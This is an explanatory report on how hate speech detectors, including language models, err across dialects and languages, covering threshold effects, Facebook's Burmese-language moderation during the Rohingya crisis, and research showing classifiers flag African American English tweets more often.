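# Dialect and Cross-Lingual Gaps in Hate Speech Detection by Language Models

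## How hate speech detectors work and how their errors are counted

Hate speech detection is the automated search for posts, comments and messages that attack people for belonging to a protected group, such as a religion or an ethnic minority. Social media companies rely on it because their users write far more than any staff could read. A detector can err by flagging a harmless post or by missing a hateful one. Detectors flag harmless posts more often when the writer uses African American English or certain other dialects, and they miss more hate in languages with little training data. The newest detectors are large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, but their wider training may not solve either problem.

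### Hate speech, dialect and language

International law has no comprehensive definition of hate speech, although the United Nations has the Rabat test for the narrower question of when speech amounts to incitement. Platforms write their own rules, and *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Das, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) compares several of them. They all cover abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it, but they differ in which traits they protect. TikTok's list includes immigration status and Twitter's does not, so a post attacking migrants as migrants could break TikTok's rules but not Twitter's.

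Offensive language means insults or profanity that do not attack a protected group. Earlier detectors did not separate it from hate speech, so they classified people who swear among friends or quote rap lyrics as hate speakers. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) therefore labelled the two separately.

A dialect is a variety of a language that people in a region or social group share, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Speakers of the language's other dialects can mostly understand it, though whether a variety counts as a dialect or a separate language is often a political question. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) describes African American English (AAE), one such dialect, as a rule-governed variety that many but not all African Americans use, as do some other people.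 For instance, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, because the bare "be" marks a habit. It is not a mistaken form of "he is driving".

Code-switching is the mixing of two languages or dialects in one conversation, often in one sentence. Hinglish, which mixes Hindi with English, is a common example. Code-switching causes trouble for systems that first identify a post's language and then pass the post to a model for that language alone.

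A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled examples for training a model. It can still be widely spoken: Bengali and Swahili have many millions of speakers, but researchers have far less data for them than for English.

### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a word list. Software compares each post with a list of slurs and flags any match, without scoring the post or considering context. Davidson and colleagues showed that this method is imprecise. They took about 25,000 tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list compiled by internet users, and had at least three crowd workers read each one. By majority judgment, only 5% were hate speech and 76% were offensive but not hate speech. One harmless tweet praising a film said, "As a gay man it's awesome to see an openly queer actor" in the lead. It was in the sample only because it contained a listed term,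 so a word list would have flagged it. Word lists also miss hate speech that uses no listed word.

A classifier learns from labelled posts instead. Davidson and colleagues turned each tweet into numbers, chiefly counts of its words and short phrases, and fitted a statistical model that gave each number a weight, so that the weighted sum matched the workers' labels as closely as possible. For a new tweet, the model estimated the probability of each of three classes (hateful, offensive, neither) and chose the most probable. It still misclassified the film tweet as hateful or offensive, apparently because of the words "gay" and "queer". It classified a tweet calling everyone but Anglo-Saxon Protestants "foreign filth" as neither. Most later classifiers are built by taking a base model, which is a language model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, and training it further on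 labelled posts.

The best known classifier is the Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. A developer sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, so researchers who test Perspective on hate speech are testing it on a related but different task. The more careful ones use its separate score for identity attacks. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 supported languages, including Hinglish but not Burmese, Amharic or Hebrew.

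Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day. Its results have also shifted over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which rescoring a standard set of prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Two studies that used Perspective in different years may therefore in effect have tested different systems.

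Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a platform acts. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, the documentation for a comment system that news sites use, gives a default of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version also scores too high, it stays hidden unless a human moderator accepts it. If the film tweet had scored 0.75 (an invented figure), Coral would have published it, while a researcher using the common cut-off of 0.7 would have counted it as toxic. Large platforms have more options. In Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to human reviewers. The reviewers' decisions become training material for the model.

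A prompted model is a general large language model that a moderator asks whether a post fits a definition of hate speech. The moderator doesn't have to collect labelled examples first. The model answers with a label and often a reason. It should label the film tweet "not hateful", because the tweet uses "gay" and "queer" to describe people, not to attack them. The threshold is harder to find in a prompted model. An operator can ask for a confidence figure and set a cut-off on it, but otherwise the system's strictness depends on the prompt's wording and the model's training. Gaps between languages also remain. *Explain the Flag* (2026) tested a hybrid system built around large language models in English, French and Greek, once with Claude and once with Llama models. In both tests, a larger share of the flags was wrong in Greek.

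A guard model is a language model trained specifically to judge whether text is safe. Operators usually use it to check what users type to a chatbot and what the chatbot answers, but they can also use it to check posts. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma take a written policy along with the text. Given a policy against hate speech and the film tweet, such a model should return "safe", and the tweet would go through. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the policy decides what counts as hate.

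Older kinds of detector are still in use. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) compares a word list, a classifier and three guard models on the same cases in eleven languages, but does not include a prompted model.

### Counting the errors

To count errors, researchers need posts that people have already judged. The following invented counts are for a detector that has checked 1,000 posts.

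| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false-flagging rate is the share of harmless posts that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of hateful posts that it fails to flag, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Many papers call these the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags, which is 100% minus the miss rate, or 80% here. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

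A high false-flagging rate hurts people whose harmless posts are removed, while a high miss rate hurts the people whom hateful posts attack. Precision matters most to the moderators who review flagged posts. It drops as hate becomes rarer, a problem that *HateDay* (2024) found on real tweets. Average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds, helps reveal this problem.

A high overall score can hide poor performance on one class. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues built had an overall precision of 0.91, but for the hate class its precision was 0.44 and its recall was 0.61. More than half of the tweets it labelled as hate were something else, and it missed 39% of the hateful tweets. The overall figure was high because most of the tweets were offensive rather than hateful, and the classifier handled those well. An average over many languages can mislead in the same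 way if most of the test posts are in English.

### One threshold, two languages

A detector can treat two languages differently even when it distinguishes hateful from harmless posts equally well in both. In a made-up example, languages A and B each have 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful. The detector sorts each language's posts into the same four groups, from most to least suspicious, but every score in B is 0.2 lower.

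| Group | Hateful posts | Harmless posts | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 18 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 25 | 72 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 180 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 630 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The platform flags every post that scores above 0.6. In language A, it flags groups 1 and 2, which together contain 85 hateful posts and 90 harmless ones. In language B, it flags only group 1, which contains 60 hateful posts and 18 harmless ones.

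| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| False-flagging rate | 10% | 2% |
| Miss rate | 15% | 40% |
| Precision | 49% | 77% |

The detector removes five times as many harmless posts in language A and leaves up far more hateful posts in language B. Yet the ranking of posts is identical in both languages, and so is the AUC, the chance that a random hateful post scores above a random harmless one (0.93). Someone who looked only at precision would conclude that the detector worked better for language B.

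Lowering the threshold for B to 0.4 would make the error rates equal, but finding that value requires labelled posts in language B, which a low-resource language lacks. Posts also do not come tagged by dialect, so a platform cannot simply keep one threshold for AAE and another for the rest of English. Where the detector ranks posts badly, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

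In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher, enough that a platform using a threshold of 0.7 would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in translation. Because machine translation might have softened the insults, the team also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, with similar results. They did not compare the scores with human judgements, so the study does not show how many of the extra removals would have been mistakes. German is a well-resourced language, which suggests that plenty of data does not guarantee scores at the right level.

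Confidence thresholds also transfer poorly between languages in newer models on other tasks. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), a single threshold let the model gpt-6-luna handle 59% of English requests automatically, but only 36% of Swahili and 27% of Javanese ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a threshold on US English that was meant to guarantee 95% accuracy for a model called Jev, but the guarantee held in only 8 of 51 language settings. Neither study covers hate speech, though there seems to be little reason to expect thresholds to transfer better there.

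### Where a gap can enter

The threshold can create a gap, but gaps often arise earlier, sometimes in the choice of posts to label. Harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets, according to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), so labellers given a random sample would spend most of their time on harmless posts. Researchers therefore search for slurs and heated topics. If a community uses some of those words in friendly talk, many of its harmless posts enter the dataset alongside real abuse, and a classifier can learn to treat the community's whole way of writing as a sign of abuse. In a language without a good list of slurs, the search finds little.

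People then label the posts, and a labeller who does not know a dialect may mistake a greeting for an insult. Labellers also make mistakes in English they know. Davidson and colleagues found a tweet labelled as hate that criticized the name of the Washington Redskins football team as racist, and they suspected that the labellers had skimmed it and reacted to the slur. Jigsaw has not documented who labelled Perspective's training data. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders can measure how much Perspective over-flags African American English but cannot establish whether the labellers, their instructions or the choice of texts caused it.

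The text used to train base models contains little AAE. Deas and colleagues searched 12 collections of web text that developers use to train language models. In all but one, a collection of strictly educational pages, AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents. The true share may be lower, because they found the texts with an automatic classifier, and native speakers who checked a sample saw AAE features in fewer than half of them. Part of the shortage comes from filtering. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how the makers of C4, a widely used collection, dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer automated filters, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than the English associated with white Americans. Developers have also used Perspective as such a filter, so its errors can pass into models that never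 use its scores directly.

The imbalance is similar for other languages. Jigsaw's engineers trained Perspective's multilingual model on 38 million labelled records, which Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A New Generation of Perspective API* were heavily skewed towards English. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97, so no sensible threshold would catch both.

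Platforms also change thresholds deliberately. In October 2023, Meta reportedly lowered the confidence its systems needed to suppress "hostile speech" from 80% to 25% for the Palestinian market (The Intercept, 2023, citing the Wall Street Journal). A lower threshold catches more hate speech but also flags more harmless posts. The number of extra false flags depends on how well the model ranks hateful posts above harmless ones in the local Arabic. The change was supposed to be temporary, but Meta had not reversed its wartime thresholds by December 11, 2023, according to a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation (in the legal database CYRILLA).

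Human reviewers can correct many of these errors if they read the language and know the dialect. Reviewers who do not may reject an appeal against the removal of a wrongly flagged post, or leave up a hateful post that a user has reported. Their decisions are also used to train the next version of the model, so their misreadings can end up in its training labels.

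## Facebook's moderation in Burmese, 2012 to 2018

When Facebook became the main way that people in Myanmar used the internet, it had almost no reviewers who could read Burmese, the country's main language. Myanmar is a mostly Buddhist country of about 50 million people, and many hateful posts there attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. The government has denied most Rohingya citizenship. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police stations, the army began what it called "clearance operations" in Rohingya villages. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) concluded that there was enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior commanders for genocide. In its detailed findings, the mission estimated that the operations killed more than 10,000 people and that over 725,000 fled.

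### How Facebook became the internet

In 2012 only 1.1% of Myanmar's population used the internet, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). A year later the government let two foreign phone companies compete with the state one, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. To attract customers, phone companies let them use Facebook without paying for data. Most phones came with the app installed, and shop owners often set up the buyer's account, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) by BSR, a non-profit consultancy that Facebook hired to study the platform's effects in the country. By 2018 around 20 million people in Myanmar used Facebook, about as many as used the internet.

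Users could post in Burmese from the start, but the menus and the form for reporting posts were in English. Facebook later added a Burmese interface with help from volunteer translators.

Outsiders warned Facebook early. In November 2013 the filmmaker Aela Callan met a Facebook vice president, Elliott Schrage, to discuss hate speech that had spread during riots in 2012, in which at least 80 people died. She told Reuters that he did not connect her with anyone who could deal with the problem. In 2014 the researcher Matt Schissler gave Facebook specific examples, including a page whose Burmese title promised genocide against all Muslims. Facebook removed that page. In July 2014 a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two men died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. The government could not reach Facebook at first and briefly blocked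 the site. Chris Tun, a consultant who acted as go-between, said that when officials began to report posts, they had to translate them into English for the company.

### How many reviewers read Burmese

Published figures for the number of Burmese-speaking reviewers differ slightly. Rio, in *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence*, dates the first reviewer to 2013 and cites Reuters for the date. The Reuters article does not give that date, but it cites internal messages that describe a single Burmese-speaking reviewer, a contractor in Dublin, working in 2014. Both accounts can be right if the contractor started in 2013. The last figure in the table comes from a statement by Facebook's product policy manager, Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*.

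| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | First one hired | Rio |
| 2014 | 1 | Reuters |
| Early 2015 | 2 | Reuters |
| During 2015 | About 4 | Reuters, Rio |
| April 2018 | "Dozens" | Rio |
| June 2018 | About 60 | Reuters |
| August 2018 | 60 | BSR, citing Facebook |
| November 2018 | 99 | Warofka |

The June figure covers only a team in Kuala Lumpur that the contractor Accenture ran for Facebook. Facebook had three more full-time Burmese speakers in Dublin that April, so the total was probably a little above 60. A Facebook official told Reuters that the exact number was "impossible to know" and that it was not enough. None of these sources gives a figure for 2016 or 2017, the years of the army's two large operations against the Rohingya.

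In 2015 Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar, or about 1.8 million for each reviewer. By June 2018 it had 18 million, or about 300,000 for each reviewer. Even these ratios may overstate Facebook's ability to moderate Burmese posts, because speaking the language was not always enough to judge them. Rio found that a Facebook job advertisement for a Myanmar market specialist listed Burmese as "ideal" but not essential. Another contractor wanted reviewers who already had the right to work in Ireland. This favoured emigrants, many of whom had left under military rule and had never seen how people in Myanmar used Facebook.

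Former reviewers of Southeast Asian posts told Reuters that they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each, and that their training favoured leaving posts up. Facebook replied that it set no quota. The reviewers worked through a queue that came mostly from user reports and did not search for hate speech themselves, so a hateful post that nobody reported was unlikely to reach them.

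Reporting a post did not always help either. Activists reported a photo of an aid worker in Rakhine State, posted with a comment calling him a traitor to the nation. Facebook replied that the photo broke no rule. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that they had reported the photo and not the comment above it, and Facebook eventually took the post down. For this reason, some people BSR interviewed asked Facebook to show reviewers the whole thread. Sawyeddollah, whom Amnesty International interviewed in 2022, had reported a post as hate speech, and Facebook replied that it did not go against its standards.

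### Two encodings for one script

With so few reviewers, Facebook needed software that could find hateful posts in Burmese. The first obstacle was text encoding, the system that assigns numbers to characters so that computers can store them. Unicode is the international standard, but most people in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a font with its own encoding. According to Warofka, Myanmar was the only country with a significant online presence that had not standardized on Unicode.

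Zawgyi and Unicode use the same range of numbers for Burmese, but they assign some of them to different characters and store some characters in a different order. For example, one Burmese vowel sign, roughly "e", appears to the left of the consonant it follows in speech. Unicode stores the consonant first, while Zawgyi stores the vowel first, as on the page. With the right font installed, a reader sees the same syllable either way, but a program that compares the two sequences finds no match.

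The use of two encodings, Unicode and Zawgyi, affects each kind of detector. Software that searches for slurs from a list typed in Unicode will miss any slur that Zawgyi stores differently. A classifier trained on posts in one encoding learns character patterns that may be absent from posts in the other, so a small supply of labelled Burmese posts is in effect split in two. To avoid this, a platform has to identify the encoding of each post and convert all posts to a single encoding before running any detector. If it misidentifies the encoding, the conversion makes the post unreadable.

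A Facebook official told Reuters that the company's systems had difficulty with Burmese because of the way fonts displayed the script, which made slurs hard to identify. Warofka wrote that the lack of a single standard made both automatic detection and reporting by users harder. By November 2018 Facebook no longer offered Zawgyi as an interface option to new users and was working on font converters.

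Conversion could not supply the missing data. People whom BSR interviewed doubted that software could learn the local context from so little Burmese text and so few translations between Burmese and English. Reuters found a post from August 2017 that told readers to kill every "kalar", a slur for the Rohingya and other Muslims, that they saw in Myanmar. Facebook's translation feature rendered it in English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistranslation does not prove that its detector failed on the post. But a reviewer who relied on the translation would not have seen the call to kill.

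### A slur inside harmless words

In May 2017 Facebook took down large numbers of posts containing the word "kalar". The word is a slur against Muslims of South Asian descent, but it is also part of ordinary words. Rio's brief for the Toda Peace Institute gives the examples "kalar pae" (chickpea) and "kalar htine" (chair). The takedown raised widespread concern that Facebook was removing posts based on the keyword alone.

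The problem is worse in Burmese than in English. English writers put a space between words, so a program can look for a slur as a separate word and ignore the same letters inside a longer one. Burmese writers do not separate every word, so the program first has to work out where each word begins and ends. Even then, it would still need to distinguish someone using the slur from someone objecting to it.

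Moderators could not safely ignore the word "kalar". Rohingya survivors told the UN mission that soldiers called them "kalar" during beatings, arrests and rapes. On August 27, 2017, a police officer who took part in the operations wrote on Facebook that he had long wanted to kill "these 'Kalar'" and had only now got to do it. Because blocking the word would also have removed recipes, moderators would have needed another way to find posts like this.

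The takedown did not remove every post containing the slur. In August 2018 Reuters could still see a post from December 2013 that used it and called for fighting the Rohingya the way Hitler fought the Jews. Either the software had missed that post in 2017 or Facebook had searched only part of the site.

Some of the most consequential posts contained no slur. The army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on Facebook that the "Bengali problem" had become an "unfinished job". "Bengali" was the army's name for the Rohingya, which implied that they were foreigners. *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (Irving, 2018) points out that the UN mission used this statement as evidence of planning and of genocidal intent. No reasonable word list would flag the post. To recognize the threat, a reviewer or a model would have to know who was writing, whom he meant and what his troops were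 doing.

### What the proactive rate leaves out

In 2018 Facebook began to publish a measure of its progress in Myanmar. The proactive rate is the share of the hate speech it acted on that it had found before any user reported it. Warofka gave these figures:

| Period | Proactive rate in Myanmar |
|---|---|
| October to December 2017 | 13% |
| April to June 2018 | 52% |
| July to September 2018 | 63% |

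In the last of these quarters Facebook acted on about 64,000 items, so it had found roughly 40,000 itself, or about 13,000 a month, and users had reported the other 24,000. Rio estimates that at the end of 2017 the company's systems were finding at most 2,000 to 3,000 items a month, assuming Facebook removed no more in total then than it did in the third quarter of 2018.

The proactive rate does not measure how much hate speech stayed up, because it excludes posts that Facebook never acted on. Suppose all 64,000 decisions were correct. Facebook would have missed 20% of the hateful items if users in Myanmar posted 80,000 that quarter, and 90% if they posted 640,000, but the proactive rate would be 63% in both cases.

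The rate can rise when detection has not improved. If the software had found the same 40,000 items but users had reported only 10,000 others, because they had given up on reporting, the rate would have been 80%. Mistaken removals can also raise it. If Facebook's software removes a post about chickpeas and nobody reverses the decision, the post counts as hate speech that the company found on its own.

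Reuters and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, searched for hateful posts directly and found more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking Muslims in Myanmar. Almost all were in Burmese, and they were still online in August 2018, some after as long as six years. Reuters showed some of them to Facebook, which removed them and said that all of them had broken its rules. This shows that Facebook was missing plainly hateful material in the same quarter it reported its best rate. It does not establish a miss rate either, since nobody knows how many hateful posts there were in total or how many Facebook had already removed.

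Estimating the miss rate would require Burmese speakers to label a random sample of posts and check which of the hateful ones Facebook had acted on. The UN mission complained that Facebook could not provide data on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar. It asked platforms to publish the number of complaints, the time taken to handle them and the number of removals, according to the recommendations reproduced in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*. Those figures would have revealed slow handling but left out the hateful posts that nobody noticed. Later outside checks, including a 2022 test with Burmese advertisements and Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), started with hateful content instead.

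### Who spread the incitement

Much of the hate speech came from ordinary users, but the army was also running a campaign. The clearest evidence is in *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence for criminal trials. The Mechanism examined posts from July to December 2017 on 43 Facebook pages, some of which presented themselves as sources of celebrity news or popular culture. It counted 10,485 items of hate speech by its own definition, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). The Mechanism's head, Koumjian (2024), wrote in *Reports on Myanmar Military’s Anti-Rohingya hate Speech Campaign* that one post drew more than 200 comments calling for the Rohingya to be shot, killed or permanently removed from the country.

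The Mechanism linked the pages to one another and to the army. Many shared creators, administrators or editors. They often posted from IP addresses that the army also used, and several pages would post the same material, sometimes within minutes of each other. The Mechanism concluded that the army was promoting hate speech against the Rohingya at the time of the clearance operations.

The 43 pages averaged about 1,750 hateful items a month. Rio's upper estimate of what Facebook's own systems found in the whole country in late 2017 is less than twice that. The comparison is rough because the Mechanism and Facebook may define hate speech differently.

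The findings also suggest that the difficulty of processing Burmese with software does not fully explain Facebook's failure. An investigator can see that supposedly unrelated pages have the same administrators, or publish identical text minutes apart, without reading Burmese. When Facebook removed the 43 pages in August 2018, it cited "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for 37 of them. The other six belonged to people or organizations that it had banned over human rights abuses. In 2017, Facebook could have looked for the kinds of signs that exposed the network, even with the few Burmese readers it had.

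### Whether the posts caused violence

The evidence that hate speech spread on Facebook is much stronger than the evidence of how it affected readers. Time reported that in March 2018 the UN mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, said social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict. The mission was more cautious in its written report that August. It called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months. It also wrote that the extent to which posts had led to violence and discrimination still needed an independent and thorough examination.

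In its longer report of detailed findings, the mission had no doubt that hate speech, including hate speech on Facebook, had significantly increased tension and made people more receptive to calls for violence. It also documented incidents in which viral posts were linked to violence, and called the link between hate speech and real acts "more than circumstantial". These findings are compatible with its call for more research, since the mission was confident that hate speech had contributed but had not measured how much of the violence would have happened anyway.

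BSR was more cautious still. It found that people used Facebook to incite violence and that posts had been linked to offline violence, but it described the relationship between the two as "not fully understood". It also warned against overestimating Facebook's link to human rights violations, because the state had the duty to protect people. BSR consulted around 60 people and kept editorial control, but Facebook paid for the assessment, and BSR stated that it was not an audit. Newspapers treated its publication as a confession by Facebook. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) argues that the assessment itself gives a different picture, and that the newspapers' impression may have come partly from Warofka's accompanying note.

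The evidence supports different parts of the claim that hate speech on Facebook contributed to the violence. The Mechanism's analysis shows that the army's campaign and the killing happened at the same time. The campaign could have been meant to prepare the public for violence or to justify violence the army had already decided on. The police officer's post shows that a man who took part in the operations hated his victims, but not that he learned to hate them on Facebook. Soldiers under orders carried out much of the killing, and the army did not need Facebook to give those orders. Hate speech may have had more effect on the civilians who joined in and on members of the public who might otherwise have objected.

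The 2014 Mandalay riots are the clearest case of Facebook content leading to deaths, because they followed a particular rumour, a false report that a man had committed a rape. The rumour was dangerous because of who the man was said to be and how tense the city already was. Such a report is not necessarily hate speech, so even a detector that caught every hateful post might have left it up.

Facebook admitted that it had done too little, but not that its platform had caused the violence. "We were too slow to respond to the concerns", Mia Garlick, its policy director for Asia Pacific, told Reuters in August 2018. Later that month, on the day the UN mission published its report, Facebook removed 18 accounts, an Instagram account and 52 pages, and banned 20 people and organizations, including Min Aung Hlaing. In November Warofka wrote that the company agreed it "can and should do more", and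 listed the new reviewers and the rising proactive rate as progress. Facebook had also begun to limit the reach of comments that its software flagged as violent or dehumanizing while reviewers checked them.

Facebook kept the data from the accounts and pages it removed, and in 2020 it began giving some of that data to the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar. The Mechanism's 2024 analysis established who had run the 43 pages and what had been posted on them, but it did not examine how the posts affected readers.

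## The discovery that African American English is flagged more often, 2016 to 2019

English has far more labelled posts than Burmese, but some English speakers still faced mistakes like Facebook's removal of posts about chickpeas. In 2019, two research teams reported that classifiers trained on popular collections of labelled tweets flagged African American English (AAE) up to 2.7 times as often as the English associated with white Americans. Tweets are not labelled by dialect, so both teams used a 2016 method that infers dialect from words and neighbourhoods.

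### Inferring dialect from neighbourhoods

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, started with public tweets from 2013 that included the sender's coordinates. They matched each tweet to a census block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 people, and looked up the percentages of residents who were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. To focus on ordinary conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. They averaged the percentages over each user's tweets and called the result "a rough proxy" for the demographics of the author and the neighbourhood.

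Someone who lives in a mostly Black area may still write standard English, so the team also needed to look at the words in the tweets. They fitted a statistical model with four vocabularies, one for each group, and assumed that every word in a tweet came from one of them. The model assigns each word to a vocabulary based on how common the word is in that vocabulary and how many of the tweet's other words come from it. The user's neighbourhood counts as ten extra words. If a user's tweets come from areas that are 70% Black on average, seven of the ten count towards the African American vocabulary.

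The program went through the whole collection 300 times and updated the vocabularies as it went. Words that appear mostly in tweets from Black neighbourhoods gradually collected in one vocabulary, the African American one. A tweet's score is the share of its words that the model assigns to this vocabulary, so a tweet full of such words scores high even if it came from somewhere else. Researchers can score tweets that have no location from the words alone, and they usually count a tweet as AAE if it scores at least 0.8.

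The high-scoring tweets contained known features of AAE. Blodgett and colleagues tested 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, and all but one ("brotha") were more likely in the African American vocabulary than in the others. "Iont", for "I don't", was 931 times as likely. Habitual "be" was 12 times as frequent among users with high African American scores as among users with high white scores.

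Many systems identify a post's language before running a hate speech classifier, and dialect can cause errors at that step. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, tested four language identifiers on 20,000 tweets. One popular program classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. Among tweets of five words or fewer, Twitter's identifier classified 74% of the white-aligned tweets as English but only 54% of the African American-aligned ones. The gap was small or absent in longer tweets. A platform that chooses a classifier by language might never check the misidentified tweets for hate speech.

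### What the score says about race

Blodgett and O'Connor hesitated to call their two sets of tweets AAE and standard English, because the model only captures words that correlate with where people live. AAE speakers and African Americans also overlap but are not the same group.

Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018), in *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, list other weaknesses of matching tweets to the census. Census figures go out of date, Twitter users don't represent the population, users who share their location don't represent Twitter users as a whole, and people tweet away from home. They surveyed about 4,000 users on their race and tried to predict the answers from the users' tweets. The better of their models built on the 2016 data had an AUC of 0.80 for African Americans, where guessing would give 0.5. A model trained on the survey answers reached 0.87 from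 text alone.

The dialect score is therefore accurate enough to compare large groups of tweets but not to determine any one person's race. A study that relies on it measures how a classifier treats a way of writing, so it provides little evidence about African Americans who tweet mostly in standard English.

### Five datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a separate classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets:

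- Waseem and Hovy's 16,849 tweets, which the two researchers labelled as racist, sexist or neither;
- Waseem's 6,909 tweets, with similar labels from feminist and anti-racism activists;
- the 2017 Davidson dataset, with its separate labels for hate speech and offensive language;
- Golbeck and colleagues' 20,360 tweets, which the researchers labelled as harassment or not;
- Founta and colleagues' 91,951 tweets, which crowd workers had labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

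The classifiers were simple, like the one from 2017. The team expected any bias to come from the training data and worried that a more advanced base model would add its own biases.

They then took 1.1 million tweets from users with high African American scores ("black-aligned") and 14.5 million from users with high white scores ("white-aligned"). They drew 1,000 random tweets from each group, ran the classifiers on them and recorded the share that fell into each class. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the shares. This procedure, called bootstrapping, shows how much the results vary between random samples.

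| Training data and predicted class | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.72 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.99 |
| Davidson 2017: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.57 |
| Davidson 2017: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.65 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.40 |
| Founta: hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.81 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.24 |

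Racism in the Waseem and Hovy data was the only class predicted clearly more often for white-aligned tweets, at 0.3% compared with 0.1% for black-aligned ones. Most of the racist tweets in that dataset attack Muslims, so its classifier was trained on few examples of anti-Black racism. Using activist labellers did not solve the problem either, as the classifier trained on their labels predicted sexism almost twice as often for black-aligned tweets as for white-aligned ones.

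Nobody had labelled the 15.6 million tweets, so these are flagging rates, not error rates. The team argued that white-aligned tweets should, if anything, contain more racist hate speech, because African Americans are often its targets. This is a good reason to doubt the hate speech figures, but a weaker reason to doubt the "offensive" ones, since anyone can swear.

### Tweets that share a keyword

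Part of the gap could come from differences in vocabulary. The form of the n-word that ends in "a", which many African Americans use among themselves without hostility, appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. "Bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. Davidson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that compared samples of 100 tweets that all contained the same word.

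| Training data and predicted class | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, tweets with the n-word form | Ratio, tweets with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem: sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Davidson 2017: hate speech | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Davidson 2017: offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Founta: hateful | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
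| Founta: abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

Most of the gap disappeared among tweets with the n-word form. The classifier trained on the 2017 data had predicted "offensive" 165% more often for black-aligned tweets, but the excess was only 20% in this subset.

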